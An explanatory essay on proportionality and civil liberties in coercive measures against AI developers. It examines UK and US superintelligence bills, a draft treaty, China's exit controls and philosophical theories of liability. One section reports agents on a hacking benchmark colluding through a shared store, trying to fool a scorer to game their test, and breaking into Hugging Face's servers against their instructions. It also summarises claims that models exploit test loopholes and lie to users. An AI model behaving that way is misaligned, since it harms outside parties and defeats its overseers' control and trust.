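# Proportionality and civil liberties in coercive measures against individual AI developers

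## What does it mean to coerce an AI developer, and why is it proposed?

A state coerces an AI developer when it compels, restricts, monitors or punishes them because of their work on artificial intelligence. It can imprison a researcher, bar them from the field, take away their passport, freeze their bank account or read their private messages. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills in 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the American bill, developers could face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026).

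### Frontier AI and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by using a computer much as an employee would. A handful of companies build them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier development.

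In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the same institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument for catastrophe. An automated training process produces a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Developers cannot read the model's goals from these weights or write goals into them by hand. Today's models already exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. Such faults do limited damage while people can still correct the model. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human ones could prevent people from correcting it, and human extinction might follow, either because the system acted to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of some other aim. Companies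 continue despite these risks, in part because each expects the others to do so. Scher and colleagues offer these points as intuitions and do not claim to have fully defended them.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, but that outcome is less precisely defined and has no date. Anyone who argues for coercion on the basis of "the risk" therefore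 has to specify which risk they mean, and by when, before others can weigh the argument.

The main reason for doubt is that the evidence does not establish the conclusion. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gave it enough access and permissions to do harm. They found rudimentary signs of the first two, mostly in laboratories, and judged the evidence insufficient to say whether today's misbehaviour would grow into loss of control. Some forecasters add that smaller disasters would probably provoke protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Other critics regard talk of doom as hype for the industry, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders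 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. Five months later, that reason for doubt looked much weaker.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI later invited three outside investigators, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened in the run from about 1,300 transcripts.

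On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in the shared store from which all the agents downloaded software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the agents began looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

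About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 already active on the message board when it began, over 90% joined, although their logs contain reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The attack wound down when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

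The incident bears on each of the conditions that Bengio and colleagues list. Agents ran for days and together reached results that the investigators think none would have reached alone, which is evidence of capability. They also knowingly acted against instructions, which is evidence of propensity. The evidence is weakest on the setting, because by OpenAI's account the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, and the main model involved was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, a passing score. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the same agents would have done graver harm in other circumstances, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The episode strengthens the early steps of the catastrophe argument but adds little support for the last step, from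 cheating on a test to disempowering humanity.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, US House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which Politico (2026) described as a response to it. In August Lieu called for the Act to be passed before the end of the year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced the bill to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, wrote of "an early warning shot".

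But the incident is an awkward example for anyone who wants to hold individuals to account. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Staff had investigated an outage on 5 July, learned that agents had gained administrator access to the shared store, closed that gap, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Somebody may have been careless, or a dozen people may each have made a reasonable decision. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate, and it did not identify a culprit.

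### Measures against people and measures against firms

An *individual measure* is a coercive act aimed at a named or identifiable person, and an *entity measure* is one aimed at a company, a data centre or a supply of chips. The Kill Switch Act is an entity measure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to slow or shut down a model. An engineer might lose a project or even a job because of such an order, but it would be addressed to the company, and the engineer would face no accusation to defend against.

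The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows the reasoning for acting against individuals as well as entities. Its main tools are entity measures: caps on the computing power used in training, and the tracking of AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers. But better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same chips, so a cap on computing power becomes less effective over time. Algorithms come from researchers, who can take what they know to another employer or country after a regulator has closed the data centre. The treaty therefore also bans some kinds of research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. On this reasoning, the case for individual measures is strongest where knowledge is scarce and computing power is cheap. Where a dangerous project still needs thousands of chips, a state can stop it at the data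 centre without acting against the staff.

### A ladder of individual measures

Individual measures differ enormously in what they take from a person. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What the state does | Liberty it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Orders a person to disclose certain work, or a colleague's, to an authority | Freedom to keep silent |
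| Vetting | Checks a person's background, contacts and finances before allowing access to a post or laboratory | Privacy and equal access to work |
| Monitoring | Follows a person's messages, computer use or movements over time | Privacy of communication and free association |
| Work ban | Forbids a person to do certain research or hold certain posts | Freedom of occupation and of inquiry |
| Travel ban | Withholds a passport or visa, or stops a person at the border | Freedom of movement |
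| Asset freeze | Blocks a person's accounts and property | Use of one's own property |
| Prison | Locks a person up | Physical liberty |

The order is only rough. A lifetime ban from the one field a scientist knows may do more harm than a month in jail, and an asset freeze can leave a family unable to pay rent before any court has heard the case. Monitoring can be hard to contest because the person being monitored may not know about it.

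Milder measures also depend on harsher ones. A duty to report has force only because those who refuse face something worse. Milder measures also tend to reach far more people. A state might imprison five researchers under a ban and vet fifty thousand, so vetting may well cause the greater total loss of liberty, even though each intrusion looks easy to excuse.

### What the measure is for

Suppose a law forbids research into methods for AI systems to design their own successors, and a researcher named Ruth Pell has worked on such methods for years. Three months after the law takes effect, the police find recent experiments on her computer, and the state holds her in custody for six months. Whether the detention is justified depends on its purpose.

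Pell's six months in detention may be a punishment. If so, the state has to prove that she ran the experiments, that she ran them after the law took effect, that she was at fault in the way the offence requires, and that six months is proportionate to the gravity of what she did. The state does not have to show that detaining her makes anyone safer, and it cannot use a forecast of catastrophe, however grim, to make up for missing proof.

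If the state punishes Pell to deter others from doing the same, it needs evidence that other researchers will hear of her case and stop, and that a lighter penalty would not have stopped them. It also needs a moral rule, separate from deterrence, that the state may make examples only of the guilty, because imprisoning an innocent Pell would frighten her colleagues just as well if they believed her guilty.

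A third aim is to stop Pell from continuing her work, since she cannot run experiments from a cell. Her past offence then matters only as evidence of what she would do next. The case for holding her depends on her marginal risk, which is how much her work changes the probability of catastrophe, given what others would do anyway. Holding her gains only a few weeks if two rival teams will publish the same method in the spring, but far more if she alone knows how to make it work. Disturbingly, the argument would be just as strong if she had never broken any law. It also doesn't justify a fixed term, because it holds only while the danger lasts, and the danger may end after six days or never.

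The investigators may instead want to know who funded Pell and who else has the code. To detain her for this, they must show that she probably knows, that they cannot find out in a gentler way, and that they will release her once she has told them. Guilt is again irrelevant, since a blameless colleague who knows more than Pell would be the better person to detain. This suggests that custody is a poor way to get information, and that a duty to report or a search of the computer would usually be enough.

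One detention can serve several of these aims at once, which is acceptable as long as each claim has its own support. It becomes a problem when the state cannot support one claim and switches to another. For example, a prosecutor who cannot prove the offence may argue that Pell is too dangerous to release anyway. That is a separate claim about the future, and the failed prosecution provides no evidence for it.

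### Two ways to justify harming a person

Whatever the purpose, Pell can object that she has a right not to be locked up. One reply is that she has lost it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who tries to kill someone out of jealousy, when the victim can survive only by killing the attacker first. The attacker has no ground for complaint and no claim to compensation. A person is *liable to defensive harm* when they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer a particular harm needed to stop a threat.

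The other reply is that Pell keeps her right, but the state may override it to prevent a much greater harm. This is a *lesser-evil justification*. In the standard example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one workman, who has done nothing to lose his right to live. Because he still has that right, the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and many philosophers hold that people harmed in this way are owed compensation. If Pell turns out to be innocent and harmless, this is the only justification the state has left, and its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe was and how much her detention did to prevent it.

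## Which measures have been proposed or used?

Two bills and a draft treaty would restrict or punish individuals in order to prevent an AI catastrophe. None was in force in December 2026. China already limits foreign travel by some of its AI specialists, but its aim is to keep their knowledge in the country. The wording of these measures matters as much as the maximum sentence, because one phrase can determine whether a law applies to a few executives or to most people who work on AI.

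### The British bill and its offences

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons the next day. An MP can present a bill of this kind before Parliament prints it, so the wording may still change. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives the presented bill a slightly shorter title than the published draft but describes its purpose in the same terms.

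That draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the damage it could do rather than by comparison with human ability. The term covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A specialised hacking system might qualify, but a system that outdid every living mathematician and could do nothing else would not.

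It would be an offence to work intentionally on developing such a system, or on "facilitating" its development. Facilitating includes any attempt to materially improve one of four "precursor skills". These are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and designing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. The accused cannot plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research. An engineer who trains an agent to break into software so that the owners can repair it could therefore be committing the main offence.

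A person could also commit this offence recklessly. Their work must have carried a substantial risk that it could develop a superintelligence or help someone else to do so, and they must have either failed to give that risk due consideration or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, people have usually counted as reckless in English criminal law only if they were aware of the risk they took. Under the draft, a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty, a standard closer to negligence.

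The draft also makes recklessness easier to prove. The court must presume a substantial risk if the person's work is materially connected with an improvement in one of the four skills. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove how much closer the improvement brings anyone to superintelligence, which is the question experts most disagree about. The Home Secretary must also prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering training data, and a relevant breach is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

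### The ban on automated research

A separate offence covers automated AI research, and it may catch more people than the ban on superintelligence. The draft defines this research as work towards AI systems that, to a substantial extent, carry out AI research and development with "material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it sets or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved these before each material stage. The prosecution need only show that the person did this work intentionally, not that the work was reckless or that anyone was close to building a superintelligence.

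Ruth Pell, the hypothetical researcher with forbidden experiments on her computer, would probably be guilty if her agents chose and ran those experiments overnight. If she had approved each stage in advance, she would have a good defence, even if the resulting model was just as capable. The offence therefore depends on how people supervise the research, and only indirectly on how dangerous the results are.

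The draft ban may also cover work meant to make AI safer. The listed activities include testing and validating AI systems and devising methods to evaluate them. A researcher who builds agents that choose their own tests to look for dangerous behaviour in other models appears to fall within the definition. The draft contains no exemption for safety research, and the ban binds the Crown, so government laboratories would have to follow it too.

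### Participants and sentences

Section 22 extends liability beyond the people who direct a project. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed the offence too. To escape liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

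Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's computing cluster learns that a team is using it for automated research. He objects in writing, but his manager overrules him and he keeps maintaining the cluster. He has probably lost the defence because he knew about the research, however sincerely he objected. To be safe, he would have to resign, refuse to support that team or go to the authorities.

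The draft bill encourages engineers to report offences. It requires the government to set up a whistleblowing scheme with protected channels, and to reduce the liability of people who give material help in catching someone else before they are under investigation themselves. It also promises whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part of the bill on enforcement. The offences that carry a life sentence are in two earlier parts, so the immunity may not cover them. A court might interpret the immunity more broadly, but an engineer deciding whether to speak cannot count on that.

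An individual convicted of the main offences or of automated research could go to prison for life. When sentencing, the court would have to consider the person's role, seniority and control over the work, any steps they took to reduce the risk, and their cooperation with the authorities. A junior participant would presumably receive a much shorter sentence than a chief executive, but the draft sets no lower maximum for junior staff. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order that the models, data, code and equipment involved be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

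### Orders that need no conviction

The Home Secretary could also issue a suspension notice before any trial, ordering a person to stop a specified activity or to stop using specified equipment. To do so, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has broken, is breaking or is likely to break the law, and that the activity creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. "Person" includes an individual, so a notice could amount to a work ban for a researcher who works alone.

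The Home Secretary can issue an emergency direction without suspecting anyone of an offence. The Home Secretary need only reasonably believe that a precursor skill in a person's AI system is at or near a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to reduce that risk. Since the recipient may have done nothing wrong, such an order could be justified only as a lesser evil, yet the draft provides no compensation.

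The emergency power has better safeguards than the suspension notice. A direction lasts at most six months, and each renewal requires a statement to Parliament. The Home Secretary must state the evidence for it, weigh its effect on lawful activity, and consider whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate. A suspension notice must state its grounds and duration, but the draft sets no maximum duration and does not require the Home Secretary to consider milder options. An official who could meet the conditions for either would have reason to choose the notice.

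Anyone who disobeys either kind of order without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for two years. The draft creates no right of appeal against the orders, but the recipient could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether the minister acted lawfully but do not normally remake the decision.

### The British government's response

The government does not support the bill and told reporters that a ban was not the right approach. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was open to narrower measures against national security risks. Stan describes a letter of 11 September in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to change course. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November.

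The bill had little chance of passing from the start because it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The draft is still the most detailed example of what a criminal law against superintelligence might contain, and campaigners elsewhere could copy its clauses.

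### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition, unlike the British one, would cover a harmless system if it was capable enough.

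The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

A third prohibition could matter more for individuals. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article opposing the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that existing models could do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems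 that the leading companies already use.

People would have to guess where a court would draw the line on "automate" before they knew whether their work was a crime, even though supporters could argue that the word ought to mean replacing researchers altogether and that today's models only assist them. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research. A defendant would face questions such as whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

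Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which makes the breadth of the prohibition more serious. Someone who never set out to build a superintelligence could risk prosecution for ignoring signs that a model had one of the six characteristics. The words "possess" and "fund" also extend the ban beyond developers. On their face, they could cover an investor or a hobbyist with a copy of a capable model at home.

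In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary released before the bill, Sanders and Casar proposed a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison for individuals and compared it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The nuclear comparison is weaker for the precursor ban than for the ban on superintelligence itself. Someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what they are building, but AI developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, and may disagree about what the tests mean.

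*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' announcement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), presents the bill as a way to control "Big Tech oligarchs" and to hold companies to their past promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. The penalties extend beyond executives, yet some of the people who might be exposed to them support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support shows that some staff consider the danger serious enough to accept such a law, but it does not amount to consent from colleagues who disagree.

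Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thought it might attract Republican support. A narrower bill could make the prohibitions clearer to researchers, but only if it defined recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the present bill mentions the term once and never defines it.

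### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would bind states and reach researchers through them. In it, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the American pause would begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility, so a small laboratory or a wealthy enthusiast could break that rule without training anything.

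The research restrictions cover research that advances AI towards superintelligence, such as better training algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A likely example of the second kind is a method for training a large model on many scattered computers, since inspectors would struggle to find the chips. A researcher could fall under the second restriction without making any AI system more capable. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted but expect that the coalition might widen them as the field changes. A doctoral student's lawful project might therefore become forbidden before it is finished.

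To enforce compliance by governments, the coalition could use export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Of these measures, only visa bans fall directly on individuals. Within each country, the coalition would rely on legal prohibitions.

Treaties of this kind normally leave offences and sentences to national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to pass criminal laws against prohibited activities but lets each decide how long to imprison offenders. Under the AI treaty, the same experiment might lead to a fine in one country and a long sentence in another. Trials could differ even more in quality, which matters because the treaty depends on China as well as the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present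 course carries a greater one.

They argue that accepting these burdens is justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and because societies already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The argument is weaker, but still has some force, for anyone who thinks the chance is far below 10%. Nuclear safety rules mainly restrict operators, through licences and inspections, so they are a closer precedent for the plan's controls on chips than for its ban on research into algorithms.

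No government has adopted the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and offer the text as a goal that states could approach in stages.

### China's exit controls

China restricts its AI specialists to keep technology and expertise in the country, not to prevent a catastrophe. The restrictions are not evidence that the Chinese government considers AI research too dangerous to continue. If anything, they are evidence of the opposite, because specialists who cannot leave can still build more capable systems in China.

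Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, allows central government departments to stop citizens who might endanger national security or interests from leaving the country. This ground does not mention AI, and it requires neither an offence nor a court decision.

Most of what is known about its use on AI specialists comes from the press. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that some staff of the AI company DeepSeek had been made to hand over their passports. Official advice, an employer's hold on a passport and a formal exit ban are different measures, though an employee may find all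 three equally hard to refuse.

Controls on a specialist's family need a separate justification, because a husband or daughter usually has no technical knowledge to take abroad. Stopping them from leaving restricts their liberty mainly to give the specialist a reason to stay or return.

The table compares the four. "Ordinary appeal" means the appeal open to anyone convicted of a crime.

| Measure | Whom it targets | Mental state | Penalty or restriction | Route of appeal |
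|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bill | Anyone who develops superintelligence, helps to, or automates AI research; companies | Intention or recklessness; intention for automated research | Up to life in prison; up to two years for defying an order | Ordinary appeal after conviction; only judicial review for ministers' orders |
| American bill | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system; companies | Intention or recklessness, according to Reason | Up to 20 years in prison | Ordinary appeal after conviction |
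| Draft treaty | States, and researchers through national law | For each state to define | For each state to set; visa bans and sanctions from other states | Depends on national courts |
| China's exit controls | Citizens whose departure officials consider a danger to national security or interests | None | Loss of the freedom to travel abroad | None in Article 12 itself |

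## Can an AI developer lose the right not to be coerced?

The British draft would let a minister give orders to people who have committed no offence. Such an order does not wrong people who are liable to it, but it can be justified against anyone else only as a lesser evil. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) distinguishes liability from desert in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If people deserve to suffer, there is a reason to harm them even when nobody needs protection, but if they are only liable, that reason disappears once others are safe. Liability might therefore justify detaining Ruth Pell while others need protection, but not giving her a fixed sentence.

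Most philosophical work on liability is about killing an attacker to save a victim. McMahan thinks much of it applies to lesser harms too, and most measures against developers are far milder than death. An engineer may have done enough to lose her right to work on a particular model but not her right to life.

### Four accounts of liability

Philosophers test their accounts on a few standard cases. In Conscientious Driver, a careful woman loses control of a well-maintained car in a freak accident and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. In Mistake, a homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, and she takes aim at him. In Cell Phone, a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill someone.

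None of these people is to blame. The table shows whether each has lost the right not to be killed, according to four accounts.

| Account | What makes a person liable | Driver | Homeowner | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being at fault for the threat | No | No | No |
| Causal | Being about to violate someone's right, with or without fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility | Having knowingly taken a risk that now threatens an innocent person | Yes | Yes | No |
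| Moral status | Having treated someone as lacking a right that they have | No | Yes | No |

In *Culpable Aggression* (2012), the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account. On this account, attackers lose their right if, without justification or excuse, they either set out to kill purposely, knowingly or recklessly, or behave in a way that they know may make others believe they are doing so. The account is appealing because people who meet all their moral obligations keep their rights. Its critics think it protects the driver too well, since the pedestrian did nothing wrong either and is about to die.

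Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, does not depend on blame. Unless somebody stops them, the driver, the homeowner and the caller will each violate someone's right not to be killed, and nobody has a right to do that. On this view, even a man whom the wind blows down a well onto someone else violates that person's right. Critics object that a falling stone would then also violate rights. Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties, but the man cannot obey a duty while he falls, so the reply does not distinguish him from the stone.

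McMahan and Michael Otsuka hold the responsibility account. Otsuka's test is whether the person was of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they were dangerous. The driver knew that even careful driving sometimes kills, and she chose to drive for her own purposes, so if either she or the pedestrian must die, it is fairer that she does. The caller had no reason to suspect that his phone was rigged. But phones can be rigged, so the driver and the caller differ only in how small the foreseeable risk was. That seems a weak basis for deciding which of them may be killed.

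Jonathan Quong's moral status account separates the driver from the homeowner instead. The homeowner takes aim because she wrongly assumes that the man at the door has lost his right to life, while the driver makes no such assumption about anyone. Quong argues that careful driving benefits everyone enough to justify its risks, so pedestrians have no right that other people refrain from it.

### The executive, the engineer and the academic

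Suppose the head of a frontier AI company says publicly that the chance of disaster is 10% or more. Unlike the caller, he cannot plead ignorance. If his systems went on to kill people, he would be liable on the responsibility account unless his work was in fact justified. He will defend himself on the culpability account, which also requires that he lack an excuse. His 10% is probably an estimate for the whole industry, and he may believe that his company makes disaster less likely because less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field. If he is right, his work lowers the risk and he threatens nobody. If he is wrong but had good reasons for his belief, he has an excuse. He is culpable if he thinks his own work adds to the danger and carries on for money or prestige.

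His public statement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a state would have to find out what he believes about his own company's contribution, and he may never have said that. If the state treated the statement as proof, other executives would learn to keep quiet about risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Clark's objection that the moral status account exempts from liability people who wrongly believe a greater good justifies harming others. Such people still accept that those they harm have rights, so they make no mistake about anyone's moral status. The exemption would cover an executive who announced that he was gambling with everyone's lives to cure cancer. If his gamble were unjustified, it is hard to believe that he would keep his full rights because he had described it honestly.

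On Ferzan's account, an engineer at the same company who sincerely thinks the work is safe is not liable, because people are reckless only about risks they are aware of, but the British draft's test of recklessness is harsher.

On the responsibility account, sincerity is not enough to protect her. McMahan asks whether people know the activity to be dangerous, or whether the person should have foreseen a more than negligible risk. An engineer whose employer publishes warnings about catastrophe looks more like the driver than the caller. But the driver accepts that cars kill people, whereas the engineer may have studied the argument for catastrophe and rejected it, as some experts do. Her disagreement may be reasonable, but she knows that other experts think she is wrong, which could make her slightly responsible if they are right.

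The academic published a training method three years ago, and a group he has never met is using it to build something dangerous. McMahan compares two people whose actions lead to harm done by someone else. A murderer's mother is not liable for what her son does, although she could have foreseen a tiny chance of it when she had him. An official who wrote bogus legal arguments so that interrogators could use torture is liable. McMahan attributes the difference to the kind of causal connection but does not say exactly which kinds make a person liable. The academic falls somewhere between the mother and the official. He supplied a means of doing harm, as the official did, but he did not want to make the harm possible.

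What the academic knew matters more than how directly he contributed to the harm. In the encyclopedia's example, one person makes arrows, a second poisons them and a third shoots a victim with them. Intuitively, all three are liable. An academic who had no reason to expect misuse is more like the caller. Even if he was responsible, coercing him now would rarely protect anyone, because the paper is already public. Coercion could be defensive only if he was about to publish something worse, or knew how to counter the misuse and refused to help.

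### When a permitted risk makes someone liable

Before starting work, a developer needs to know whether AI research is like driving or like making a phone call. Susanne Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, shows why this is difficult. Asking whether the harm was foreseeable doesn't separate the two cases, because neither the driver nor the caller could foresee it if "foreseeable" means that it would surprise nobody, and both could if it means that somebody could imagine it.

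A numerical threshold does not solve the problem, because the size of a risk depends on the group used to estimate it. The estimate for an experienced owner walking a gentle dog changes depending on whether the group is all dog walkers or only experienced owners of gentle dogs, and often neither figure is the correct one. The same problem is worse for AI researchers, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate.

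Burri's solution is to look at duties of care. An activity is foreseeably dangerous if people may do it only while taking certain precautions. Drivers must learn to drive and slow down in bad weather, but nobody has to take precautions before switching on a light. The harm must also come from a danger that the precautions are meant to prevent, so a driver is not responsible if the sound of the passing car startles a heart patient to death.

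This test suits AI because people can apply it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who trains a frontier model has a duty to test it for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft, so under this test the training is foreseeably dangerous. Whether the academic's work was too depends on whether people in his field had a duty to check for misuse before publishing. A duty to protect the privacy of people in his training data would not be enough, because it guards against a different danger.

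Burri then argues that taking a foreseeable risk does not by itself make a careful person liable. The responsibility account rests on the idea that it is fair for people to bear the costs of their own choices. She argues that this holds only in a society that meets five conditions:

- People have substantially equal opportunities.
- The person who took the risk could reasonably have avoided it.
- Everyone knew that those who take such risks would have to bear the full cost if things went wrong.
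- There are separate moral reasons for putting the cost on them.
- The people at risk do not impose similar risks in return.

Burri thinks the real world does not generally meet these conditions. She imagines a driver who finds walking painful and dislikes driving, but whose life would be much worse if she stayed at home. It would be unfair to make her bear the consequences of a gamble she would gladly have avoided.

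AI developers are in a better position than this driver, which weakens their complaint. Many could find well-paid work elsewhere, and the risk runs mostly one way, from a small number of builders to everyone else. But the condition about shared knowledge is a serious obstacle, because nobody told an engineer who joined a laboratory in 2022 that she might later lose her career to make up for the risk. Burri concludes that culpability is probably the better basis for liability, because a person who acts wrongly could have avoided it even in an unjust society. Her argument makes it harder to hold a careful engineer liable, but not a reckless executive.

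### Whether the threat must wrong someone

All four accounts assume that people become liable only by threatening to wrong someone. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) rejects this assumption. In its main example, Alma can use up natural resources or conserve them. If she uses them up, life will be slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later. But her choice changes who is born. The people alive in that poorer future would have lives worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so she would not make any of them worse off.

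Bowen and Goodrich think that Alma acts wrongly even though she wrongs nobody. If someone harmed her moderately to stop her, she would have no claim to compensation, which suggests that she is liable. They therefore propose that people can be liable only if their action is impermissible all things considered, whether or not it wrongs anyone. They suggest that causing human extinction may also be wrong without wronging anyone.

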